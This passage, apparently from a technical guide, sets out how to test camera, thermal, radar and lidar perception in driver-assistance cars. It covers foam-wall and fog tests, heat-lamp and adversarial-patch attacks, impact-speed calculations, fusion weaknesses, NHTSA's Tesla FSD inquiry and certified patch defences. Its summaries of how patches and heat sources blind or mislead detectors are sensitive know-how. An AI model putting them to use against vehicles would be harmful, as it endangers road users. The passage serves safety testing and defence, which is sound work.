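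The other tests are more relevant to ordinary driving. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Alleged Self-Driving Tech Defeated By YouTuber With Cartoon-Style Foam Wall* reports that the Tesla stopped from 40 mph for a child-sized mannequin standing in the road and detected it when it "ran" out from behind a car, but hit it in artificial fog. In a simulated downpour, the water at first hid the mannequin from the Lexus's lidar, but the car still stopped in time. Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* says the Tesla "struggled to detect the mannequin in adverse weather conditions".

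Viewers soon accused Rober of faking the wall test. In *Mark Rober’s Tesla video was more than a little weird*, Hawkins (2025) reviewed their objections for The Verge. Several of them are relevant to judging any public demonstration.

Some viewers doubted that Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, was on at all. Rober released more footage showing it engaged a few seconds before the crash. It switched off just before impact, and Rober put the gap at 17 frames in a post quoted by The Express Tribune. If the camera recorded 30 frames a second, that was a little over half a second, in which a car at 40 mph covers about 10 metres. Rober said he wasn't touching either pedal, but some of Tesla's defenders suggested that his hands on the wheel had disengaged the system.

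Either way, the car had shown no sign of stopping by then, so the late switch-off is a poor excuse for the failure. Hawkins notes that Tesla itself attributes a crash to Autopilot if the system was active within the previous five seconds. A test plan should include a similar rule.

The unknown number of runs is a bigger problem. Rober engaged Autopilot at 39 mph in the original video and at 42 mph in the later footage, which suggests at least two takes. As Hawkins says, that is normal for a YouTube video, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without a count of all the runs and their outcomes.

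Luminar's involvement also drew suspicion. The company lent Rober the Lexus and promoted the video on its website, then removed it. Rober said he received no payment. Even with no conflict of interest, the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of lidar, because a prototype Lexus and a showroom Tesla differ in their software, brakes and much else. A better design would have used the same car with its lidar on and off, and included an unpainted wall, since the Tesla might have hit that as well.

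Tesla's supporters also objected that Rober should have used Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced system, which still requires a supervising driver. Kyle Paul, a Tesla owner, tried this within days. Carscoops reports that in every run, his 2022 Model Y, with Tesla's older HW3 computer, failed to detect a similar printed wall until it was inches away. A Cybertruck with the newer HW4 hardware stopped every time. According to Tesla Oracle, the Model Y ran version 12 of the software and the Cybertruck ran version 13.

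The objection was only partly right. Using the more advanced system made no difference on the older car. The Cybertruck's success shows that a Tesla without lidar could pass the test, but the vehicle, hardware and software were all different, so we can't tell from the repeat which change mattered. Paul didn't repeat the fog or water tests. Drivers are much more likely to meet a pedestrian in fog than a painted wall, and Rober's test is still weak evidence for that case because the fog wasn't measured.

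### Heat lamps and thermal cameras

Some developers add thermal cameras, which record the heat objects give off and help find people in darkness and fog. Paint doesn't hide a warm body from these cameras, but another source of heat can. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) describes three weaknesses that a $20 ceramic heat lamp can trigger.

The simplest way to hide an obstacle from a thermal camera is to reduce its contrast with the background. The camera maps the temperatures in a scene to 256 brightness levels. If the scene spans 40 degrees and a pedestrian is 5 degrees warmer than the background, dividing the levels evenly makes the pedestrian about 32 levels brighter. Adding a lamp hot enough to widen the span to 240 degrees reduces that difference to about 5 levels. Many cameras redistribute the levels to preserve detail, but this stops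 working in scenes with widely varied temperatures.

The researchers mounted three cameras on a car and drove at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lamp. Three research detectors missed the pedestrian in every image from one camera and in 43 to 78% of images from another. The 100% miss rate may overstate the danger, because in a related night test the team had set that camera to behave as it would in a scene with widely varying temperatures.

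The lamp can also make a false pedestrian appear in a thermal camera's images. Thermal cameras recalibrate every few minutes, and a hot, person-shaped object in view during calibration can leave an imprint that lasts until the next one. On the moving car, the detectors classified the imprint as a person in at least 55 to 92% of images, depending on the camera. The team had to hold the heat source 3 metres from one camera and half a metre from the other two to create the imprint. Exploiting the third weakness, reflections inside the lens, also required a lamp within a metre or two.

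Adding an ordinary camera helped some systems more than others. By changing the contrast, the lamp cut one combined system's pedestrian score by 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, but another's by only 0.31. These were research models, and none was used to brake a car.

Heat can also disguise a person. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, describes clothing with hot and cold patches that changes a person's outline, and a $5 board of light bulbs that reduced a detector's precision for pedestrians by 34.5% in recorded video. Track tests of these attacks need a heated dummy, because a dummy at air temperature barely stands out in a thermal image even without a disguise. The control is the same clothing or board, left unheated.

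## From a misread image to an unsafe manoeuvre

Some perception errors still leave the car enough time to stop. To start judging how much a measured error matters, a tester can compare the distance at which the car detects the obstacle with the car's stopping distance.

### Turning lost detection range into an impact speed

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It starts braking 0.5 seconds after detecting the obstacle and then slows at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. It covers 10 metres during the delay and 20²/(2 × 7), or 28.6 metres, while braking, so it needs 38.6 metres to stop.

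Now suppose dirt on the windscreen or a patch on the obstacle postpones detection until the car is 25 metres away. After the delay, it has only 15 metres left for braking. For a car with speed v, delay t and deceleration a that detects the obstacle at distance d:

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(d − vt))

In this case the car hits the obstacle at √(400 − 210), or 13.8 m/s, which is about 50 km/h. If the number under the root is negative, the car stops in time. If d is less than vt, it hits the obstacle at its initial speed.

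To apply this, the tester measures the distance at which the car reliably detects the target, with and without the manipulation. The table assumes that this distance is 50 metres without the manipulation.

| Loss of range | Detection distance | Impact speed from 72 km/h | Impact speed from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 m | Stops | Stops |
| 30% | 35 m | 25 km/h | Stops |
| 40% | 30 m | 39 km/h | Stops |
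| 50% | 25 m | 50 km/h | Stops |
| 60% | 20 m | 58 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 70% | 15 m | 65 km/h | 32 km/h |

At 72 km/h, losing the first 10 metres of range has no effect, but losing another 5 causes a 25 km/h collision. In road tests by Stowe, Beale and colleagues, rain reduced one camera's range, but a car relying on it would still have stopped in time from this speed because the camera tracked its target beyond 100 metres. A low-speed test can miss a serious problem, because a car that loses half its range still stops in time from 50 km/h (last column).

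The delay and deceleration should come from the car's own clean runs. If the obstacle is moving away at a constant speed, v is the difference between the car's speed and the obstacle's. The formula also assumes the car brakes fully once it detects the obstacle. The Toyota in AAA's water test did not, so a calculated impact speed doesn't replace a measured one.

### Why a high miss rate can be harmless

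Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that published studies of attacks on stop signs had counted the frames in which a detector missed the sign, but nobody had checked whether a car would then drive past it. Much of the later work on whole cars takes up this criticism.

The researchers printed stop signs with RP2, SIB and FTE, the three attacks that a later team tried on four production cars. They filmed each sign from 45 metres down to 4 and ran the video through four detectors to measure the detection rate in each of nine stretches of the approach. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign while a program randomly discarded detections to match the measured rates. The car's other software included a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system and speed control from OpenPilot. They made ten runs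 at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The five combinations of attack and detector had average success rates of 5 to 71%, but the car never crossed the stop line.

Even the 71% is misleading, because it averages all nine stretches, including those beyond 20 metres, where that detector couldn't find an unaltered sign either. By the same calculation, an unaltered stop sign would have a "success rate" of 66%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

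Some of the other attacks hid the sign, but only when the car was too far away for it to matter. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. With SIB on the sign, YOLO v3's detection rate fell to 38% between 20 and 25 metres but was still 90% between 15 and 20 metres, so the car had time to brake.

The tracker also filled gaps between detections. With one common setting, it starts tracking an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. If each frame has an independent 60% chance of a miss, the chance that six particular frames are all misses is under 5%. Another published setting requires 40 misses in a row, which would almost never happen at that rate.

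Wang and colleagues then optimised the attack patterns for the stretch of road where they would affect the car, from where the detector can first find the sign to where the car can no longer stop. They also gave more weight to small images of the sign, because a car at constant speed records more frames while the sign looks small. The average success rates of three attacks rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points. But at speeds where the car always stopped for a clean sign, the share of runs in which it crossed the line rose from zero to about 70%.

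The original result of zero also depended on the car braking hard. In further runs at 35 mph, one of the older attacks never worked when the car could brake at 6 m/s². When the car braked at 3.4 m/s², it ran the sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. A car that brakes more gently has to start braking further from the sign, where the attack was more effective.

The criticism is also weaker for pedestrians. An older patterned T-shirt caused simulated collisions in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned version in 82%. The finding that published attacks had no effect on driving therefore applies to particular stop-sign attacks in one simulated car.

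### When a low miss rate hides a danger

Tracking can also make an attack more dangerous. Suppose a camera delivers 20 frames a second and the tracker needs four detections in a row to start a record. In clear conditions this takes 0.2 seconds. If a patch makes the detector miss half the frames at random, the average wait is 30 frames, or 1.5 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car travels an extra 26 metres before it reacts. For an obstacle normally detected at 50 metres, this is equivalent to detecting it at 24 metres, and the car hits it at about 51 km/h.

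Real misses also tend to cluster in consecutive frames. Wang's simulation discarded detections independently in each frame, which made long runs of misses less likely and made it easier for the tracker to keep the sign. The simulation may therefore have underestimated some attacks.

Even rare false detections can be dangerous, as when a Tesla stopped for a stop sign shown on a billboard for a fraction of a second. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) compared patches designed to stop a car with patches designed to steer it. They used three complete driving programs from a public competition in the CARLA simulator and computed the patches with full access to each program's neural network.

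The stopping patches worked on all three programs. In the detailed test of one program, TCP, a patch of random noise had no effect. The steering patches changed the direction that the networks of TCP and another program, NEAT, predicted, but neither car left its lane. Both programs compare the network's direction with the next GPS point on the route and use the GPS direction if the difference is too large. When the researchers turned this rule off, the patch steered TCP out of its lane. NEAT still stayed in its lane, probably because of how its controller turns a planned path into steering.

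These steering attacks would have counted as successes if measured frame by frame. But Wong and colleagues calculated that the GPS rule alone made them impossible against TCP in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. None of the three programs had a comparable check that could overrule an unnecessary stop. This is a reason to test production cars for false braking, but it doesn't show that they would stop, because they may have such a check.

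### What closed-loop tests have found

Many tests of driving software use recordings. *AD²* (2026) calls these open-loop tests and considers them insufficient, because the software's decisions can't change what the camera sees next.

*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) tested 32 kinds of image change at five strengths, measuring both open-loop and closed-loop performance. In the open-loop part, a network called SegFormer labelled every pixel of recorded scenes as road, vehicle and so on. Its score was the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, so a perfect score was 1. In the closed-loop part, a different network, DAVE-2, controlled steering and speed on ten roads in each of two simulators. A run failed if the car left the road or took more than 200 seconds.

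| Image change | Labelling score | Runs completed in Udacity simulator | Runs completed in Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Scattered bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Stronger colours | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Scattered pixels did the most damage to the labelling but almost none to the driving, while a change in contrast did the reverse in one simulator. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SegFormer did the labelling and DAVE-2, a different network, did the driving. It still shows that a tester can't use one network's image score to choose the conditions most likely to crash a car driven by another.

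Results also differed between the two simulators. Snow stopped most runs in one and hardly any in the other, perhaps because the simulators model the car's movement differently and the researchers trained DAVE-2 separately for each. A closed-loop result from a single simulator is therefore also weak evidence about a real car.

A car can also drive badly in runs it completes. With Poisson image noise, the car completed every run in Udacity but drove almost twice as fast, averaging 50 seconds per run instead of 97. With Gaussian noise, it completed 86% of runs, but a measure of how much it wandered in its lane rose from 2.8% to 44.8%.

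Much less closed-loop evidence comes from physical vehicles. In March 2026, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reported tests on a small robot car travelling at 1 to 2 m/s. Each attack was tested in ten runs, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack. The main measure was how far the steering command differed from its average in runs without an attack.

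Projected lane lines produced a steering deviation of 0.274, compared with 0.018 in normal driving. The other attacks assumed that someone had already broken into the car's computer. The largest deviation from altered images was 0.419, caused by a pattern that the car's own computer calculated while driving. These calculations also cut the frame rate by 68.5%, but the altered images seem to have caused most of the steering error. An attack that only delayed the images cut the frame rate by 75% and produced a deviation of 0.067.

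These figures describe steering commands, and the researchers didn't measure lane departures or collisions. A deviation of 0.274 could mean a brief twitch or a steady turn off the road. The experiment shows that projected lines can affect a moving vehicle, but not how dangerous the effect is.

### Measuring the outcome

An attack can have a high success rate without causing more collisions. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes patches designed to make driving planners choose unsafe paths. On one recorded drive, a random texture had a 100% "attack success rate" against one planner but left its collision rate unchanged. Across a larger set of drives, the collision rate was 38.4% when software altered each frame separately and 13.6% with a single fixed patch. Tests that alter each frame separately can therefore greatly overstate the effect of a printed patch.

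Four measures cover most of the harm a misreading can cause.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | Lowest value during the run of distance divided by closing speed | A car that creeps to within centimetres of an obstacle |
| Impact speed | Closing speed at the moment of contact | Near misses |
| Lateral deviation | Greatest sideways distance from the path in clean runs | How long the car stayed there |
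| Unneeded braking | Peak deceleration and speed lost when the road is clear | The danger from traffic behind |

Minimum time to collision is useful when the car never touches the target. If a car closes on an obstacle at 10 m/s from 20 metres away, its time to collision is 2 seconds. But a car 1 metre away and closing at 0.25 m/s has a time to collision of 4 seconds, so the tester should also record the smallest gap.

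All these measures need a baseline. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran OpenPilot in a simulator without any attack. The minimum time to collision was 5.7 seconds behind a car at steady speed but 0.85 seconds behind one that braked suddenly to a stop. OpenPilot crashed in 10 of the 20 runs with the braking car. In another situation, it came within 7 centimetres of a lane line.

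To allow for such differences, *ReasonBreak* (2026) subtracts the deviation in a clean run from the deviation under attack. It counts an attack as successful only if the average excess stays above a threshold for a set number of consecutive moments. A short swerve can be hidden by an average over the whole run, and noise can look like a swerve if only a single moment is checked.

Unneeded braking needs separate test runs with no obstacle on the track. If a car brakes to a halt from 20 m/s for an obstacle that isn't there, a driver following 20 metres behind at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react, travels 30 metres before braking. Even with equally good brakes, that driver will hit the car. A car that stops and won't move again also needs a separate category. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) records such cars as "blocked"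 and treats them as a less severe failure than cars that leave the road, which is reasonable unless the car has stopped on a motorway.

### Does radar or lidar rescue a deceived camera?

A printed pattern doesn't affect a radar echo, so it seems that a car with radar would brake anyway. Chen and colleagues provide the strongest support for this. In their simulation, a car approached slower traffic at 50 mph while software added 10 to 38 metres to the distance that OpenPilot estimated from its camera, as earlier patches on a leading vehicle had done. They ran 120 simulations for each combination of safeguards.

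| Safeguard | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Emergency braking that uses the false distance | 19% |
| Driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds | 40% |
| Emergency braking with its own undeceived sensor | 100% |

The researchers assumed that the sensor gave the right distance, so the 100% result shows the value of an independent sensor, not how well an actual radar would perform. About a tenth of the runs without an attack had also ended in accidents, so the attack didn't cause all the accidents that the braking prevented.

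Independent braking was much less useful when the attack affected steering. It prevented 41% of those accidents, by stopping the car before it left its lane. Radar that measures the distance to the car ahead can't correct a false lane line. A driver who reacted in 1 second prevented 77.5% of the accidents, compared with 40% for one who took 3.5 seconds.

The evidence against the claim comes mainly from networks that mix the sensors' data before detecting objects. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) attacked six networks that combine cameras with lidar, using patches that affected only the camera images. A patch on an object reduced its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156, although the lidar data were intact. Patches on the road hid nearby objects from two of the networks but did not disturb at least one other. The researchers needed full access to each network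 to compute the patches, so an outside attacker would probably do worse.

Radar doesn't seem to help this kind of network much either. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five research networks on recorded drives. They blurred or distorted the front camera's images while leaving the radar data alone, then altered the radar data while leaving the images alone. In one network that estimates distance, even the weakest vertical blur raised the average error from 2.0 to 7.2 metres. Removing 70% of the radar points raised it only to 2.1 metres.

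Blurring the images lowered the two object detectors' scores by up to 25%, but this figure may understate the problem. The recordings come from a car with six cameras, and the researchers altered the images from only one. Several kinds of strong blur all lowered the scores by almost exactly the same amount, so the detectors may have missed nearly everything in front of the car and kept their remaining score from the other five views.

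Zhou and colleagues explain that these detectors usually find possible objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match them. This protects the car from false radar echoes, but if the camera misses an obstacle, the software may discard the echo that would have revealed it. A system that brakes on radar alone avoids this weakness but brakes unnecessarily more often, because it reacts to harmless echoes.

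An attacker can also try to deceive several sensors at once. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 3D-printed object from 2021 that evaded every tested detector combining camera and lidar, and a 2024 study that used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar together. Such objects are harder to make than a printed patch because their shape has to mislead the lidar as well. Most of this evidence also comes from tests of components rather than whole vehicles, and Khan and colleagues found that few of the 48 studies they reviewed had attacked combined sensors.

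Fusion therefore limits the harm most reliably when another sensor can trigger the brakes without confirmation from the camera. An outside tester can check this with two soft dummy cars that look identical, one with a normal radar echo and one with a very weak one. The test vehicle approaches each dummy both when the dummy has a plain cover and when it has a patterned one. If the pattern causes collisions only with the weak-echo dummy, the radar was compensating for the camera. If it causes collisions with both, the radar either could not compensate or was not permitted to trigger the brakes on its own.

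## Whether the car notices that it cannot see

A car with a muddy or dazzled camera can still be safe if it detects the problem early enough to slow down or hand over to the driver. This function, called degradation detection, needs its own test because a test that counts only collisions can pass a car that lacks it. If someone smears mud over a camera and the road happens to be clear, the car may drive for a kilometre without incident while unable to detect a stopped lorry.

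### How a car can check its own view

The simplest check for a blocked camera measures how much each part of the picture changes from frame to frame. If one part stays almost the same while the car is moving, something is probably covering it, because dirt on the windscreen moves with the car and so stays in the same place in the picture. A clear sky or an unlit road also changes very little, so the check can give false alarms. It doesn't work when the car is stationary.

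A soiling classifier is a neural network trained on pictures taken through clean and dirty lenses. It may divide the picture into tiles and label each one as clean, partly see-through or opaque, so that the car can tolerate a dirty corner but react to dirt that blocks its view of the lane. The network works best on dirt like that in its training pictures, so a tester should try tree sap and road salt as well as mud.

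Glare and fog need other checks because they can spoil the picture even when the glass is clean. If the camera is already using its shortest exposure and a large group of pixels is still at the maximum value, it probably can't detect much in that direction. Fog reduces contrast more at greater distances, and software can measure this on lane lines. Suppose a line has a contrast of 0.5 at 10 metres and 0.25 at 30 metres. In uniform fog, the contrast halves every 20 metres, so a detector that needs a contrast of 0.1 would lose the line at about 56 metres.

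With a half-second delay and hard braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at up to 89 km/h can stop within 56 metres. It could therefore slow to a suitable speed instead of switching off. The software would need a safety margin, though, because a grey lorry in fog has less contrast than white paint.

Other checks compare sensors. If the radar repeatedly detects solid objects on a road where the camera detects none, the camera may be blocked, although radar also picks up harmless echoes. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views, or check whether the movement in the picture matches the speed of the wheels. These comparisons fail when the same problem affects both sources, as when two cameras sit behind one dirty windscreen.

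A general fall in the detector's confidence scores is another warning sign. But a vehicle that the detector misses has no score, so a road hidden by glare can produce the same output as an empty one. In the Munich tests of light-bending film, the scores hardly changed even though objects appeared in the wrong places. Developers can also run several separately trained networks on the same picture and treat large disagreements as a sign of uncertainty.

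None of the checks on picture quality is likely to catch a computed sticker, which leaves the picture sharp and well exposed.

Outsiders can rarely find out which checks a production car uses. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the American road-safety regulator NHTSA requests the training data and classification threshold for two parts of Tesla's software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Both are therefore probably trained classifiers.

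### Missed alarms and false alarms

A classifier produces a score, and the maker has to choose the threshold above which the car reacts. The table uses invented figures to show what three thresholds might do in a car that drives for 10,000 minutes, with its camera seriously degraded for 100 of them. The software scores the picture once a minute.

| Threshold | Degraded minutes recognised, out of 100 | False alarms in 9,900 clear minutes | Share of alarms that are genuine |
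|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| Medium | 85 | 99 | 46% |
| Low | 97 | 495 | 16% |

With the low threshold, the car misses only three degraded minutes but gives a false alarm every 20 minutes in clear conditions, so most drivers would soon ignore the alarm. With the high threshold, false alarms come about 16 hours apart, but the car drives for 40 degraded minutes without a warning. Even the medium threshold, which is wrong in only 1% of clear minutes, produces more false alarms than genuine ones because clear minutes are far more common.

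A maker can reduce false alarms by waiting for several high scores in a row, but this delays genuine alarms. Suppose the software checks the picture every second, with an 85% chance of recognising real degradation and a 1% chance of a false alarm. Requiring three alarms in a row would cut the chance of a false alarm to one in a million, if the errors were independent. It would also raise the average wait for a genuine alarm from 1.2 to 4.2 seconds. At 72 km/h, the car would travel 60 metres in those extra three seconds. In practice, false alarms would fall much less, because the empty sky that caused one error is usually still there a second later.

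The right threshold also depends on how the car reacts. A false alarm that runs the windscreen washer is a minor nuisance, while one that brakes the car on a motorway can cause a crash. A low threshold makes sense for mild responses and a higher one for switching off.

NHTSA asked Tesla how many times each of its two classifiers raised an alarm correctly, raised one falsely, missed one, and correctly raised none. It also asked about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless slowing in poor visibility, including any trade-offs. A maker can reduce complaints about needless slowing by raising the alarm threshold, but the resulting missed alarms may not become apparent until there is a crash.

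An outside tester can measure missed alarms fairly quickly by blocking the camera repeatedly. False alarms take much longer to measure, because ten hours of clear driving without a false alarm are still compatible with a true rate of about one every three hours.

### Timing each step

In the same letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for four intervals, for each condition and severity in which the system hands control to the driver:

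- from when the obscurity first comes into view to when the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from the first detection of the condition to any alert to the driver
- from the alert to disengagement

The agency also asked whether the car brakes, slows or steers at or before disengagement. This is a good template for a track test. An outside tester usually can't observe when the car detects the obstruction, but can measure the total time from the obstruction to the alert.

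| Moment | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Obstruction appears | A switch on the obstruction lights a small lamp in view of a camera in the cabin |
| System recognises it | The maker's internal log |
| Driver receives an alert | The cabin camera and a microphone |
| Car slows or disengages | An accelerometer, satellite positioning and the car's display |

The taxi company can reuse its graded mud plates by mounting each one on a slide that drops it in front of the camera in a fraction of a second. The car drives at a steady speed on an empty track with the function switched on. The crew drops the plate and leaves it there until the car disengages or the run reaches a time limit. The safety driver watches the road throughout, ready to take over.

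Some runs should use a clear plate, because the plate's sudden movement in front of the lens might trigger an alarm by itself. After each run, the crew removes the plate, records how long the function takes to return, and then switches the car off and on so that a stored fault doesn't affect the next run.

Fog and low sun arrive gradually, so the tester has no obvious moment to start timing. The tester can film a marker board with the fixed-exposure camera from the glare tests and start timing when the board's contrast falls below a chosen value. The test plan has to state that value, because a lower one would start the timing later and make the car's response look faster.

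The tester also needs to know whether an alert comes early enough to be useful. If the car relies on the driver to brake, the distance it needs after the obstruction appears is:

distance = speed × (time to alert + driver's reaction time) + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a car's view is obstructed while it is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 150 metres from a stationary obstacle. If the system recognises the obstruction after 2 seconds, alerts the driver half a second later, and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, the car covers 100 metres before it brakes. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 28.6 metres, so the car stops 21 metres short of the obstacle. If recognition takes 4 seconds instead, only 10 metres remain for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at 58 km/h.

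The type of alert affects the driver's reaction time. A driver who is looking at the road may miss a small symbol on the screen but hear a chime at once. The tester should record each alert's colour, position, sound and duration, and whether the driver can dismiss it. NHTSA says a 2024 Tesla update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asked why, and requested any studies of the effect on drivers.

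### Three cars with degraded radars

The Virginia Tech study by Stowe and colleagues is one of the few to report on self-diagnosis in production cars. They put degraded samples in front of the radars of three cars and tested forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

| Car | Warning and braking with degraded radar | Fault message |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | Impaired by all three severities of epoxy | After about 15 minutes |
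| Vehicle 2 | No malfunction | None |
| Vehicle 3 | No malfunction | During the tests |

The figure for Vehicle 1 comes from an extra trial. The researchers fitted the most severe epoxy sample to one radar and repeated the braking test about three times before the car reported an error. The car then switched off collision warning, emergency braking and cruise control, and displayed a symbol indicating that it needed service. The functions came back only after the researchers removed the sample and restarted the car.

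Vehicle 2 never reported a fault, but its warning and braking still worked, so there may have been no fault to report. Vehicle 3 gave a message although those functions also still worked, so the message could have been a useful early warning or a false alarm. Vehicle 1's result is the most worrying because it was the car whose braking had suffered, and it took 15 minutes to report the problem, in which time a car at 72 km/h travels 18 kilometres.

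A slow diagnosis is reasonable for a fault that develops over months, such as grime building up behind a bumper, because the car can collect plenty of evidence before alerting the driver. It is useless for mud that lands in a second. Testers should include at least one run of half an hour or more, because a two-minute run would have missed Vehicle 1's self-diagnosis.

Stowe and colleagues say that how a car responds to a failed health check also varies by maker, model and configuration. Three cars and a single timed trial are too few to show how common a 15-minute delay is, and the timing applies only to radar. In AAA's water test, the cars gave no warning that water had impaired their cameras.

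### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The largest public inquiry into whether cars detect their own degraded vision concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver assistance system for city streets and motorways. NHTSA opened the inquiry, preliminary evaluation PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four crash reports. It covered about 2.4 million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each Tesla had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. One struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury.

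On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The closing summary of the first stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes and still one death. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert about the cameras until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

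By then the agency had changed its description of the problem. In 2024 it described a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility, and in 2026 a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. The alleged defect is therefore that the driver doesn't find out in time that FSD's cameras are performing badly, rather than the bad performance itself, which every camera has in fog.

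Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and created the degradation detection system as it moved to cameras alone. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reports that Tesla's engineers had advised against removing the radar. Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. It later analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the update might have affected three of them if it had been installed.

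NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that opened the new stage, extends the concern to the updated system. It raises the number of vehicles to 3,203,754, partly by including newer model years, and adds six recent incidents that may be related.

Nobody can calculate a crash rate from these documents, because NHTSA hasn't published the distance that FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust. The nine crashes should be compared with that distance rather than with the 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla also described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that this may have led to under-reporting.

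### Tesla's photon-counting claim

Tesla's manuals require an attentive driver at all times. The company also says it has largely dealt with glare. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA wrote in March 2026 that it didn't know when the update had gone out or which cars had it.

The phrase seems to mean that FSD's network works from the sensor's raw measurements instead of a processed picture. This could help with moderate glare. In the earlier example of a pedestrian against a low sun, lens flare added 1,000 units to the 80 from the coat and the 240 from the road. Ordinary image processing might lose the little contrast that remains. But if each unit is one photon, the two counts still differ by 160, while the random variation in each is only about 35, the square root of the total.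 A network given the raw counts could detect the coat.

It couldn't do so if the flare saturated both pixels. Thick fog or dust is even harder. If only 1% of the light gets through, the difference shrinks to fewer than two photons, and random variation in the light scattered by the fog easily hides it. So photon counting may reduce the effect of glare, but "eliminates" is too strong, and the claim barely addresses the crashes in fog and dust.

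Some of Tesla's public statements go further. The agency's letter quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who posted that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to someone who had said that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA asked Tesla whether this and 14 other examples match what the system can do. Separately, NHTSA objected to a Tesla function that could encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. A driver who believes such statements, or is half asleep, will need more time to respond to an alert than the 2.5 seconds in the calculation above.

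### Where the case stands

An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026). It isn't a finding that the cars are defective. In its July letter, the agency gave Tesla until 12 August to answer and asked for the background material for an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", because the document seemed relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

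NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 requests to 23 September, including those on individual crash records, the design of the alerts, the photon-counting work and the trade-off between false and missed alarms. The answer on the timing of recognition, alerts and disengagement was still due in August, but neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published it. In early December 2026 the investigation still appeared to be open, and there was no public sign of a recall.

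## Repairing weaknesses and testing again

Most repairs to a perception system help against some manipulations but not others, as Tesla's update to degradation detection seems to have done. Many also make the car perform slightly worse in ordinary driving.

### Training on damaged and manipulated pictures

The most direct repair is to add correctly labelled pictures of the failure to the network's training data. This suits dirt, fog, worn paint and stickers like those in the new pictures. The maker can send the retrained network to existing cars as a software update, although *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) notes that rebuilding and redeploying a mature model is expensive. Training can also replace one error with its opposite. Keen Lab suspected this had happened with Tesla's lane network, which was hard to trick into missing a real lane line but accepted a few stickers as one.

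One version of this repair comes with a mathematical guarantee. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, trained networks to work with PatchCleanser, a defence that covers parts of a picture with square masks. It makes 36 copies of the picture, each with a mask in a different place, so at least one mask covers any single sticker up to a set size.

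Suppose a sticker makes the network read a 30 limit as 80. The copy whose mask hides the sticker gives 30, while the others may all give 80. The software then adds a second mask to the copy that gave 30, trying every position. If the answer is always 30, the software accepts it. A wrong answer can't pass this check, because one of the second masks will cover the sticker.

This works only if the network can read the sign under all 666 combinations of one or two masks. An ordinarily trained network could do so for only 4.8% of test signs, because a mask over the middle hides the digits. Training on pictures covered by random pairs of masks raised this to 60.0%. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports a similar figure, 62.1%, for PatchCleanser on everyday photographs with a slightly smaller patch.

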